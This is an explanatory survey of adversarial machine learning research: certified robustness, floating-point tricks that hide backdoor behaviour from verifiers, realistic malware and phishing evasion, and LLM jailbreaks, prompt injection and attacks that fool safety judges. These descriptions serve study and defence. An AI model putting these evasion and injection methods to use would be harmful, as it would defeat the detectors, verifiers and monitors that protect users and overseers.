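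The narrower CIFAR10 network from the competition fits this explanation. Its designers trained it with MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, and it reaches 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues list 78.8% and 64.4% for the method. But tuning has not closed the gap at 8/255, where De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations.

### Large images

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it needs only their predictions on noisy copies of the input, but its guarantee against small changes to every pixel weakens as images get larger. The method certifies a straight-line distance $R$. Changing all $d$ colour values by $\varepsilon$ moves the image by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the certificate covers such changes only up to $\varepsilon = R/\sqrt{d}$. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2.3 steps out of 255 on a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values,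 but only a third of a step on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528.

Covering 4 steps on ImageNet would require a radius of about 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify at most about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. A network could recognise very little in images with that much noise. Changing the type of noise has not solved the problem. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that converting the straight-line guarantee in this way gives state-of-the-art results for per-pixel changes.

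One response is to use Lipschitz-bounded networks, like those that Massena and colleagues built for prediction sets. If the score can change at most $K$ times as fast as the input, a score of $s$ certifies the prediction within a distance of $s/K$. Multiplying the limits of a deep network's layers gives a valid $K$, but it is usually much larger than necessary. Hu and colleagues keep the bound tight by building layers from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts of the image. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1, and don't need noisy copies of the input.

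This removes the limit on network size, but the limit on image size remains because these certificates also use straight-line distance. SortNet avoids converting from that distance by directly limiting how fast the output can change when every pixel changes at once. It has the best result on CIFAR10 for pixel changes of up to 8/255, but on TinyImageNet it certified only 18.2% of images, compared with 28.2% for the method of Melis and colleagues.

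### Rounding and deployment

Proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the guarantees of two verifiers.

Rounding has also complicated the competition. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require an exact check of the attacked input and a single fixed version of the software for running the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs very close to a boundary, the verdict still depends on that software.

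The problem is worse if the supplier of the network is dishonest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a proof about a network on paper can fail completely for the network in use. Their simplest trick relies on the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives the correct answer, 1. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0, because that format cannot store $2^{24} + 1$ and drops the 1. Szász and colleagues gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes this sum, and used the neuron's output to switch on hidden behaviour. The network classified 98.11% of digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

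Other versions detected the order in which the computer added numbers. With the same software and graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it processed digits one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten verifier set-ups missed both the precision trick and the hardest of the order-based tricks, although none of the systems tested triggered the latter.

An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a neuron, and ordinary rounding should matter only when the proof has almost no margin. The risk is greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of every operation in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error.

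A verifier could also widen each sum by the standard worst-case bound on rounding error, which holds for any order of addition. For the sum above in 32-bit arithmetic, this bound is about 4, so the widened range would include both 0 and 1 and the verifier would not miss the hidden behaviour. However, it could no longer prove some true properties.

### A statistical guarantee

In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) bound how often attacks can succeed instead of certifying individual inputs. Their main example is support vector regression, which predicts a range for a number by drawing a band around a line. A prediction is wrong if the true value falls outside the band.

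For each example, the user specifies a region containing everything the attacker could turn it into. The adversarial risk is the probability that any part of a new example's region lies outside the band. Suppose the line has a slope of 2, the band extends 1 above and below it, and the attacker can shift the input by 0.1. The shift moves the centre of the band by 0.2, so an example is safe only if its true value was within 0.8 of the centre before the attack.

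The method calculates upper and lower limits on this risk from the training data. Both limits hold together with a high probability that the user chooses in advance. They are not certain to hold because the training examples are a random sample and could be unrepresentative. A simpler test gives a similar guarantee. If 300 new examples all passed an exact check, we could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. The method's advantage over this test is that it needs no new examples.

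The guarantee covers every attack within the chosen region, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. The region can be larger than the one used in training, so a user can test a model that had no adversarial training. The method assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the data, but the training examples and future unattacked inputs must be independent draws from the same distribution. As with prediction sets, a fraudster who chooses which transactions to submit violates this condition. The theory covers only models trained by certain kinds of optimisation, such as support vector methods, and generally excludes ordinary deep networks.

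Certified accuracy is also an estimate from a sample. A figure of 66.0% on 10,000 test images could differ from the true rate by about one percentage point through chance alone. A certificate for a new input doesn't have this sampling error. It guarantees that the model's label will stay the same if the input is perturbed within the certified limit, but the label may still be wrong.

### A lower score that holds or a higher one that may fall

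On CIFAR10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, a defender who wants proof of robustness must accept much lower accuracy. SortNet has 40.4% certified accuracy and classifies 54.8% of clean images correctly, while the leading empirically tested network has 73.7% accuracy under attack and 93.7% on clean images. The tested network has the higher expected accuracy under attack unless there is more than a 45% chance that a new attack will reduce its 73.7% to zero.

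The chance may well be that high for a new kind of defence, since attackers broke or weakened seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study. It is probably much lower for plain adversarial training, which has held up since 2017. The tested network is therefore the better choice for most uses of an image classifier.

Expected accuracy is the wrong measure when one failure could be disastrous. The competition includes networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The properties they must satisfy cover ranges of flight conditions rather than small changes to individual examples. Verifiers can handle networks of this size, so there is little reason to accept a test score instead of a proof.

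Between these extremes, the choice depends on how likely the higher score is to fall, and one conference from 2018 is a poor basis for estimating that. Tracking how far published scores fell over the following five years, separately for each type of defence, would give a much better estimate.

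## Whether the modelled attacks match real ones

A model can pass every attack test, or be proven robust, and still fail against an attacker who makes changes outside the perturbation set. That set depends on a cost function, and Vorobeychik argues that researchers mostly chose theirs by the conventions of their field, with little analysis of threats. Early security work measured changes in the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm, while work on images prefers $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$. Norms suited image researchers because keeping $\varepsilon$ small was an easy way to make a change invisible. Researchers in malware and intrusion detection also usually use norms, although they know how poorly norms fit those problems.

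In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether any real attacker needs to make an invisible change. They sorted attackers by what each attacker is free to submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can see | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
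| Anything that does not look suspicious | Getting past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Someone streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. Spammers often write a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

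Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change when measured by a norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' digit-recognition network, which had withstood many attacks within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

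### Changing the features and changing the object

An attacker who alters an image can set each pixel directly, but a malware author can only change the program from which the detector computes its features. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where the features include the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. A machine that makes 10 connections of 100 bytes each sends 1,000 bytes. An attack on the features might make a small change, lowering the total to 900 and leaving the other two alone, but no traffic could produce those three numbers.

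*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on an attacker who has to produce a real object.

1. The attacker needs changes that software can make automatically, such as adding code to a program.
2. The object must keep its function, so malware must still do its damage.
3. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
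4. It must survive routine clean-up, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

If $z$ is the original object and $\varphi$ computes its features, the attacker looks for a sequence of changes $T$ that meets these constraints and makes the detector label $\varphi(T(z))$ harmless. The result has the features

$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is the set of side effects. Adding a function call to a program, for example, may mean adding the libraries and parameters that the call needs. These alter other features, which may help the attack or spoil it, and the attacker usually can't calculate the effect in advance.

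Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack of this kind on two detectors of malicious Android apps, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear classifier that checks for features such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The attack copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. The copied code never runs because the attack puts it behind a condition that is always false, though analysis tools have trouble working this out.

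When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, the attack succeeded on every malicious app that the code-copying software processed without errors. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than DREBIN did, but the finished apps were similar in size and complexity to those that evaded DREBIN. Counting changed features had therefore overstated how much harder Sec-SVM was to evade. The result applies only to detectors that analyse a program without running it.

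### Training on features and testing on files

Unrealistic attacks might still be good enough for training. Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and colleagues tested this on four detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017). SL2013 and Hidost use the paths that exist in a file's internal structure. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version uses the numbers themselves, and the other uses only whether each is zero.

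To train a defence, the researchers simulated an attacker who changes features to minimise

$$f(x) + \lambda\,\|x - x_M\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for malice, $x_M$ holds the features of the original malicious file, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of moving away from it. They added the altered feature lists to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process.

They then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of actual PDF files. It opens each new file in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check that it still does harm, and then makes further variants of the most promising ones. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

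| Detector | No defence | Trained on feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training on feature changes was enough for PDFRate but left large gaps in the other two detectors. The remedy was mostly to hold constant a handful of conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. One example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues used an automatic method to find 8 such features among SL2013's 6,087 and 7 among Hidost's 961. In the third column of results, the simulated attacker could not change these features.

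Fixing the conserved features probably helps because an unrestricted attacker deletes the script, and the detector then learns that a file without a script may be malicious. Such a file is harmless, and guarding against it makes the detector rely less on its best evidence. Fixing these features also reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

The conserved features are not enough by themselves. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features stopped EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that spells important tags in hexadecimal code, which PDFRate fails to recognise. The attack always defeated the version of PDFRate that used only conserved features, but the full detector, trained with those features fixed, still caught 98% of the files.

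Detectors trained on EvadeML, a realistic attack, did well in the last column of the table but badly against other attacks. MalGAN, which adds features of harmless files to malicious ones, always got past most of them, but never got past the detectors trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed. MalGAN is a weak test of realism because it produced lists of features and no actual files. However, an attack that used real files, hiding malicious code inside harmless PDFs, also defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. EvadeML represents one attacker's methods, while the cruder model of feature changes covers many.

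Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on unrealistic attacks helps more in some fields than in others. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they trained detectors on examples generated by projected gradient descent, none of which obeyed the rules of network traffic. On one dataset, this still raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0% to 100%. For film reviews, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. Training on typing errors raised accuracy under that attack from 5.5% to 9.3%, while training on synonym replacements raised it to 17.7%. For Windows malware, training on unrealistic attacks brought little or no benefit.

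The realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the features in nearly the same direction for the botnet data, but not for malware. A defender could check this on a small sample before choosing how to train. Using unrealistic examples can save a lot of time, because a realistic malware example took 45 seconds to generate and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

### What attackers have been seen to do

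*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. The paper also uses data from a security company's phishing detector, which is based on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were simply unlike anything in its training data.

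*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tricks in 100 of the remaining phishing pages. The company's name appeared in an unusual style on 25 pages and was missing from 16. Another 11 stretched the logo, and 6 disguised the words "Log in". The attackers' intent is unknown, so some of these may be sloppy design rather than deliberate evasion.

People who attack detectors in contests also seem to rely on experience. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both worked only from their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure how demanding an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out the time the winners spent thinking. Of the 88 papers on adversarial learning that Apruzzese and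 colleagues found at four leading security conferences, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

Real detectors also consist of more than one model. Facebook's spam system has several layers, the first of which block high-volume activity such as repeated queries, and a spammer has to get past them all. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often study models in isolation, though in practice models are parts of larger systems. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model to be more practical.

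*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic changes to phishing pages that require few resources made detectors 3% to 10% worse, although some detectors were immune to the most realistic changes.

None of this shows that gradient attacks never happen. A successful one might go unnoticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. Their evidence is also from 2021 and 2022. If attackers choose the easiest attack, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, software that automates the harder ones could change that choice. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find a weakness that gradients would reveal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a query attack based on random changes could replace them.

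Practitioners' lack of concern is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it may seem, because people who would not recognise an attack cannot tell us much about how often attacks occur. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed professionals and found that those with a security education worried more about attacks on models, while an education in machine learning made no significant difference. The survey had only 12 respondents, so this is very weak evidence. But they also cite interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their models.

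### Whether small-norm robustness is necessary

The usual argument for norms is that they were never meant to describe real attackers. Goodfellow, who helped introduce them and is also a co-author of Gilmer's, intended them as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. A fixed rule lets researchers compare hundreds of defences. A model that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will also fail against one who can make those changes and others, so on this view small-norm robustness is necessary for security, even if far from sufficient.

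Failing a norm test implies that a real attack exists only if the attacker can make every change that the norm allows. This is roughly true of someone who uploads an image file. For other objects, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack requires a feature change that fools the model and respects the limits on real objects. Such a change guarantees a real attack only if the attacker knows how to produce every feature change within those limits. A malware author usually does not, so a detector may fail a norm test only because it mislabels programs that cannot exist.

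Simulated and real attacks gave different results on the version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is zero or non-zero. Simulated feature changes evaded it, and it took several rounds of retraining to stop them. Yet EvadeML, which modifies real files, had failed on all 100 files before any retraining. Stronger mimicry attacks did get some files past the classifier, so the simulated attacks had some value as a warning. But robustness to small-norm changes was not necessary for stopping EvadeML, and the Android results show that it isn't sufficient either. In malware detection, the case for training with norm-based attacks depends on whether it helps against real files, and Tong and colleagues found that it often does.

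Researchers still use norms to test security classifiers. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports that one attack on a malware classifier succeeded 77.7% of the time with a perturbation limit of 0.25 and 100% with a limit of 0.75. These limits apply to features, so the success rates do not measure how much work a malware author would have to do.

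Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on phishing addresses. Its accuracy, averaged over allowed changes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, was 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients and 0.36 under the Square attack. The first attack failed because a decision tree's score changes in steps, like the staircase described earlier. Both attacks can also produce inputs that match no real web address, because many of the features take only two or three values. For example, if half of all addresses have some yes-or-no feature, its standard deviation is 0.5, so the attacker may move it from 0 up to 0.15, although its value for a real address is always 0 or 1.

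### Checking a threat model against evidence

A threat model is a prediction about what attackers will do, so a defender can test it. The most direct test would be to fix the perturbation set, then collect attempted attacks and count how many fall inside it. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts do, and the model's robust accuracy within the set is 90%. The defender can then rely on the model to classify only about 54 of the 100 correctly, because the robustness test doesn't cover the other 40. The sample has to include failed attempts, because successful ones over-represent whatever the current defence handles badly. Some attackers, including many spammers, start from scratch instead of modifying an existing input. For them, the defender would also have to define the set as everything that carries the payload, rather than as changes to an input.

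Incident records are the easiest source to use, but they miss attacks that went unnoticed or unreported. They can also include cases that are poor examples of real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It argues that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Decoys can capture some of the attacks that incident records miss. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the security company Zenity Labs, describes a network of fake AI agents set up to record what attackers try.

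Field trials test the defence directly. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) applied adversarial training to a detector of malicious software packages, and tested it on live data and on packages the researchers had altered. A stronger trial would randomly divide traffic between the old and new detectors for several months and compare the losses from each. It would need to last long enough for attackers to notice the new detector and respond.

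Experiments with people can measure things that neither of these can, such as how much time an attack takes and whether it fools its victim. A phishing page that gets past the detector does no harm if everyone recognises it as phishing. In a study with 126 participants, some pages that had evaded a real detector fooled most people, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. A defender could use such results to set the cost function, giving a high value to changes that take hours of skilled work or make the page easy to recognise. Vorobeychik notes that adversarial training can use a model of how human attackers behave, since the method works with any source of attacks.

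### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must cover inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples or model evasion") and tampering with training data. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud, one of the fields where attackers are most active.

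The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if the European Parliament and the Council have adopted them.

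Article 15 specifies no perturbation set, norm or minimum score. It requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so each provider decides which attacks to prepare for. A lender could report its model's accuracy under small changes to every feature, including an applicant's age, which no applicant can change. The article also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and these could require evidence that applicants or attackers actually make the tested changes.

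## Validation when the model is a general language model

Calculating robust accuracy requires knowing the right label for each test input and the set of changes an attacker can make. For a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, nobody knows either. People use these models to write code, summarise contracts and ask about their health, so errors can't be counted on a single task. The answers are free text, and people disagree about which are failures.

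The attacker can also usually type anything. Image researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image so that the correct label would stay the same. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the model is right to answer "dog". But a developer who never wants a language model to explain how to build a bomb wants no input to produce that explanation, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to.

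Without a bounded set of inputs, a verifier has no defined robustness claim to prove, and a developer can train only against attacks that somebody has already found. Testers also lose the usual check for a faulty attack, which is to remove the limit on how much it can change the input and see whether it always succeeds. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, while people writing attacks by hand still succeed.

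### The case that the field is not making progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that adversarial research on language models is making no progress because its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences described earlier. The paper covers six areas of research, of which jailbreaks and prompt injection are the closest to evasion attacks.

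A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. "Harmful" content has no formal definition, so early studies searched the answers for set phrases, and later ones mostly ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues call circular. Finding the worst attack is also harder than with images. Gradients are less useful because text is made of discrete tokens, and no formula measures harm, so automated searches optimize a substitute objective and do little better than random search. Human experts have found the strongest attacks, though the evidence for this dates from 2024 and today's models may be much better attackers. Even if they are, nobody has a way to show that a search has found the worst case.

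In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. The danger is greatest when the model is an agent that can take actions such as sending email. The attacker again has almost unlimited freedom, and a realistic test needs working tools and accounts, which take a lot of effort to build. Many studies instead simulate the tools and use a language model to judge whether the attack worked.

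Rando and colleagues list defining success as a problem for prompt injection too, but their discussion suggests it is a smaller one. A program can check, for example, whether the agent sent an unauthorised email. Some test environments already use such checks to measure both the attack's success and the agent's usefulness.

They also respond to four more optimistic views. One is that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that studying real systems is worthwhile when the harm is clear and immediate, but think that scientific understanding needs formally defined problems. They see little hope for the broader problem, since even robustness to small image changes remains unsolved after a decade.

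Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to keep recognising guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that several harmless-looking answers can add up to a harmful one.

Some companies rely on layers of filters around the model. These filters protect users but make the whole system harder for outsiders to test, and weaknesses that researchers cannot study may cause worse failures later.

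The last view is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but not of the worst ones. If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1% per attempt, someone who can make 500 independent attempts still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish the paper's main claim. If measurement is as poor as Rando and colleagues say, it can't show that progress has stopped either. Their argument better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether the field is progressing.

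### Judges that err and judges that attackers can fool

Most studies of jailbreaks now count successes with an automated judge, a language model that labels each answer harmful or harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit that Schwinn also worked on, compared the labels of four such judges with human labels for 6,642 answers. The answers came from four open models, which were given plain requests and several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59%.

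Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%. Asking judges for their confidence would probably not help much, since small changes to a prompt can also distort a language model's stated confidence.

The near-chance accuracy was measured on hard cases. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were plain refusals. Accuracy over all answers is probably much higher, but whether an attack counts as a success depends on the flagged answers.

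False alarms matter most when an attack produces many answers and counts as successful if the judge flags any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. With 1,000 harmless answers to the same request, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and with 10,000, a false alarm is almost certain. One attack in the audit could use up to 10,000 answers. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This correction may lower the rates too much, since it leaves out harmful answers that the first judge missed.

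The human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The audit counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Other researchers argue that counting useless instructions as harmful exaggerates the danger.

Judges also miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. They then had the answers rewritten in three other styles, which barely affected how people labelled them. Separately, they tried three simple attacks on the judges that left the harmful content in place. The table gives the worst result among the three styles and the worst among the three attacks.

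| Judge | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed after a change of style | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard | 12% | 4% | 4% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers but missed every harmful answer under attack, so a ranking on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which judge to trust. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for two percentage points, but the larger differences are far too big to be due to chance. Judges that check whether an answer is correct have similar weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists an attack that made such judges accept up to 80% of wrong answers.

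The judges in both experiments are small, specialised models, several of them now old, and stronger judges may do better. A study that uses a newer judge still needs to measure that judge's errors on the models and attacks it tests.

### Missing error rates, changing models and fixed attacks

A defence can achieve a perfect score against jailbreaks by refusing every request. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the study also reports the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence refuses. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the researchers choose, since there is no standard set for a general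 model.

Closed models cause a different problem, because their developers can change them without telling anyone. In 2023, researchers found that attacks prepared on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some of those models resisted the same attacks soon afterwards, but Schwinn and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the developers had made them more robust or only blocked those particular attacks. A later study can't repeat the original test if that version of the model is no longer available. If a closed model also judges whether the attacks succeed, a change to the judge can change the measured success rate even when the model under test stays the same.

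*Coin Flip* excludes closed models, partly for this reason and partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. This makes its results easier to reproduce but less informative about the models most people use.

Many tests also use a fixed list of known attacks, although adaptive attackers have overcome many published defences. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that outside researchers will correct weak claims about language models as they did for image classifiers, because the experiments take much more computing and human effort. Without proper tests, a weak defence could keep its good reputation for years.

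Benchmarks leave out some kinds of attack. An agent with long-term memory may read something harmful today and act on it weeks later. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a few misclassified papers are less likely to explain the complete absence of such a benchmark.

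### Whether simpler problems would help

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to divide the problem into parts they can measure. A study might test only whether a model uses slurs, since slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general. They suggest that companies offer researchers access to fixed versions of their models for guaranteed periods, and that reviewers favour open models and shared rankings over attacks on the newest commercial product.

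Their most specific proposal is to train a model to reveal a hidden key only in response to a secret input. An attack would succeed if it extracted the key. Evaluators would not need a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and they would know in advance that a successful attack exists.

Hidden keys would also show how likely testers are to find a weakness, which image researchers rarely know. If testers extract the key from 30 of 100 models with hidden keys, their success rate on this kind of weakness is about 30%. If the probability that a defence is sound starts at 22%, as before, a failed attack by these testers would raise it only to 29%. The estimate carries over to real defences only if hidden keys are about as hard to find as real weaknesses, and the designers could easily get this wrong. For example, no search would find a long random key, even in a model that complies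 with a harmful request after a simple rewording.

Earlier evidence is mixed on the usual objection that success on toy problems does not transfer to real ones. Image networks trained against one kind of change often failed against others, but training on unrealistic feature changes protected some PDF detectors against real malicious files.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection. People have found simple rewordings that automated attacks missed and that got past most leading models, and real systems include filters and monitoring that a toy problem leaves out. They present their proposal as an addition to research on real systems. They also note that filters can check the meaning of a request and of the answer, an advantage image researchers never had, and that such filters have done well in tests. This weakens the argument that the failure to defend against small image changes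 leaves little hope for language models.

### What developers offer as evidence

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. Each developer decides what to include in its cards. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's card for that model lacks many things that Anthropic's cards include, which makes it hard to compare the two companies' models.

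They also organise red-teaming, in which people try to make the model fail. Sharma and colleagues (2025), whom both position papers cite, used thousands of hours of red-teaming to test filters that screen requests and answers. This gives much better evidence than a fixed list of attacks because people can adapt, but testing one version provides little evidence about a later one.

Outside evaluators could check the developers' claims, but until recently they had limited access and often little freedom to publish. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI required review and approval of the published summary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. They therefore missed risks that arise when a company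 uses the model internally before release, and risks that depend on how well the company monitors it.

Both companies announced wider access in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. METR has six people at Anthropic and can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

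METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is an example of what such terms allow. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not see all the evidence, but they learned of a disagreement that a system card might have left out.

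OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce taking part on narrower terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

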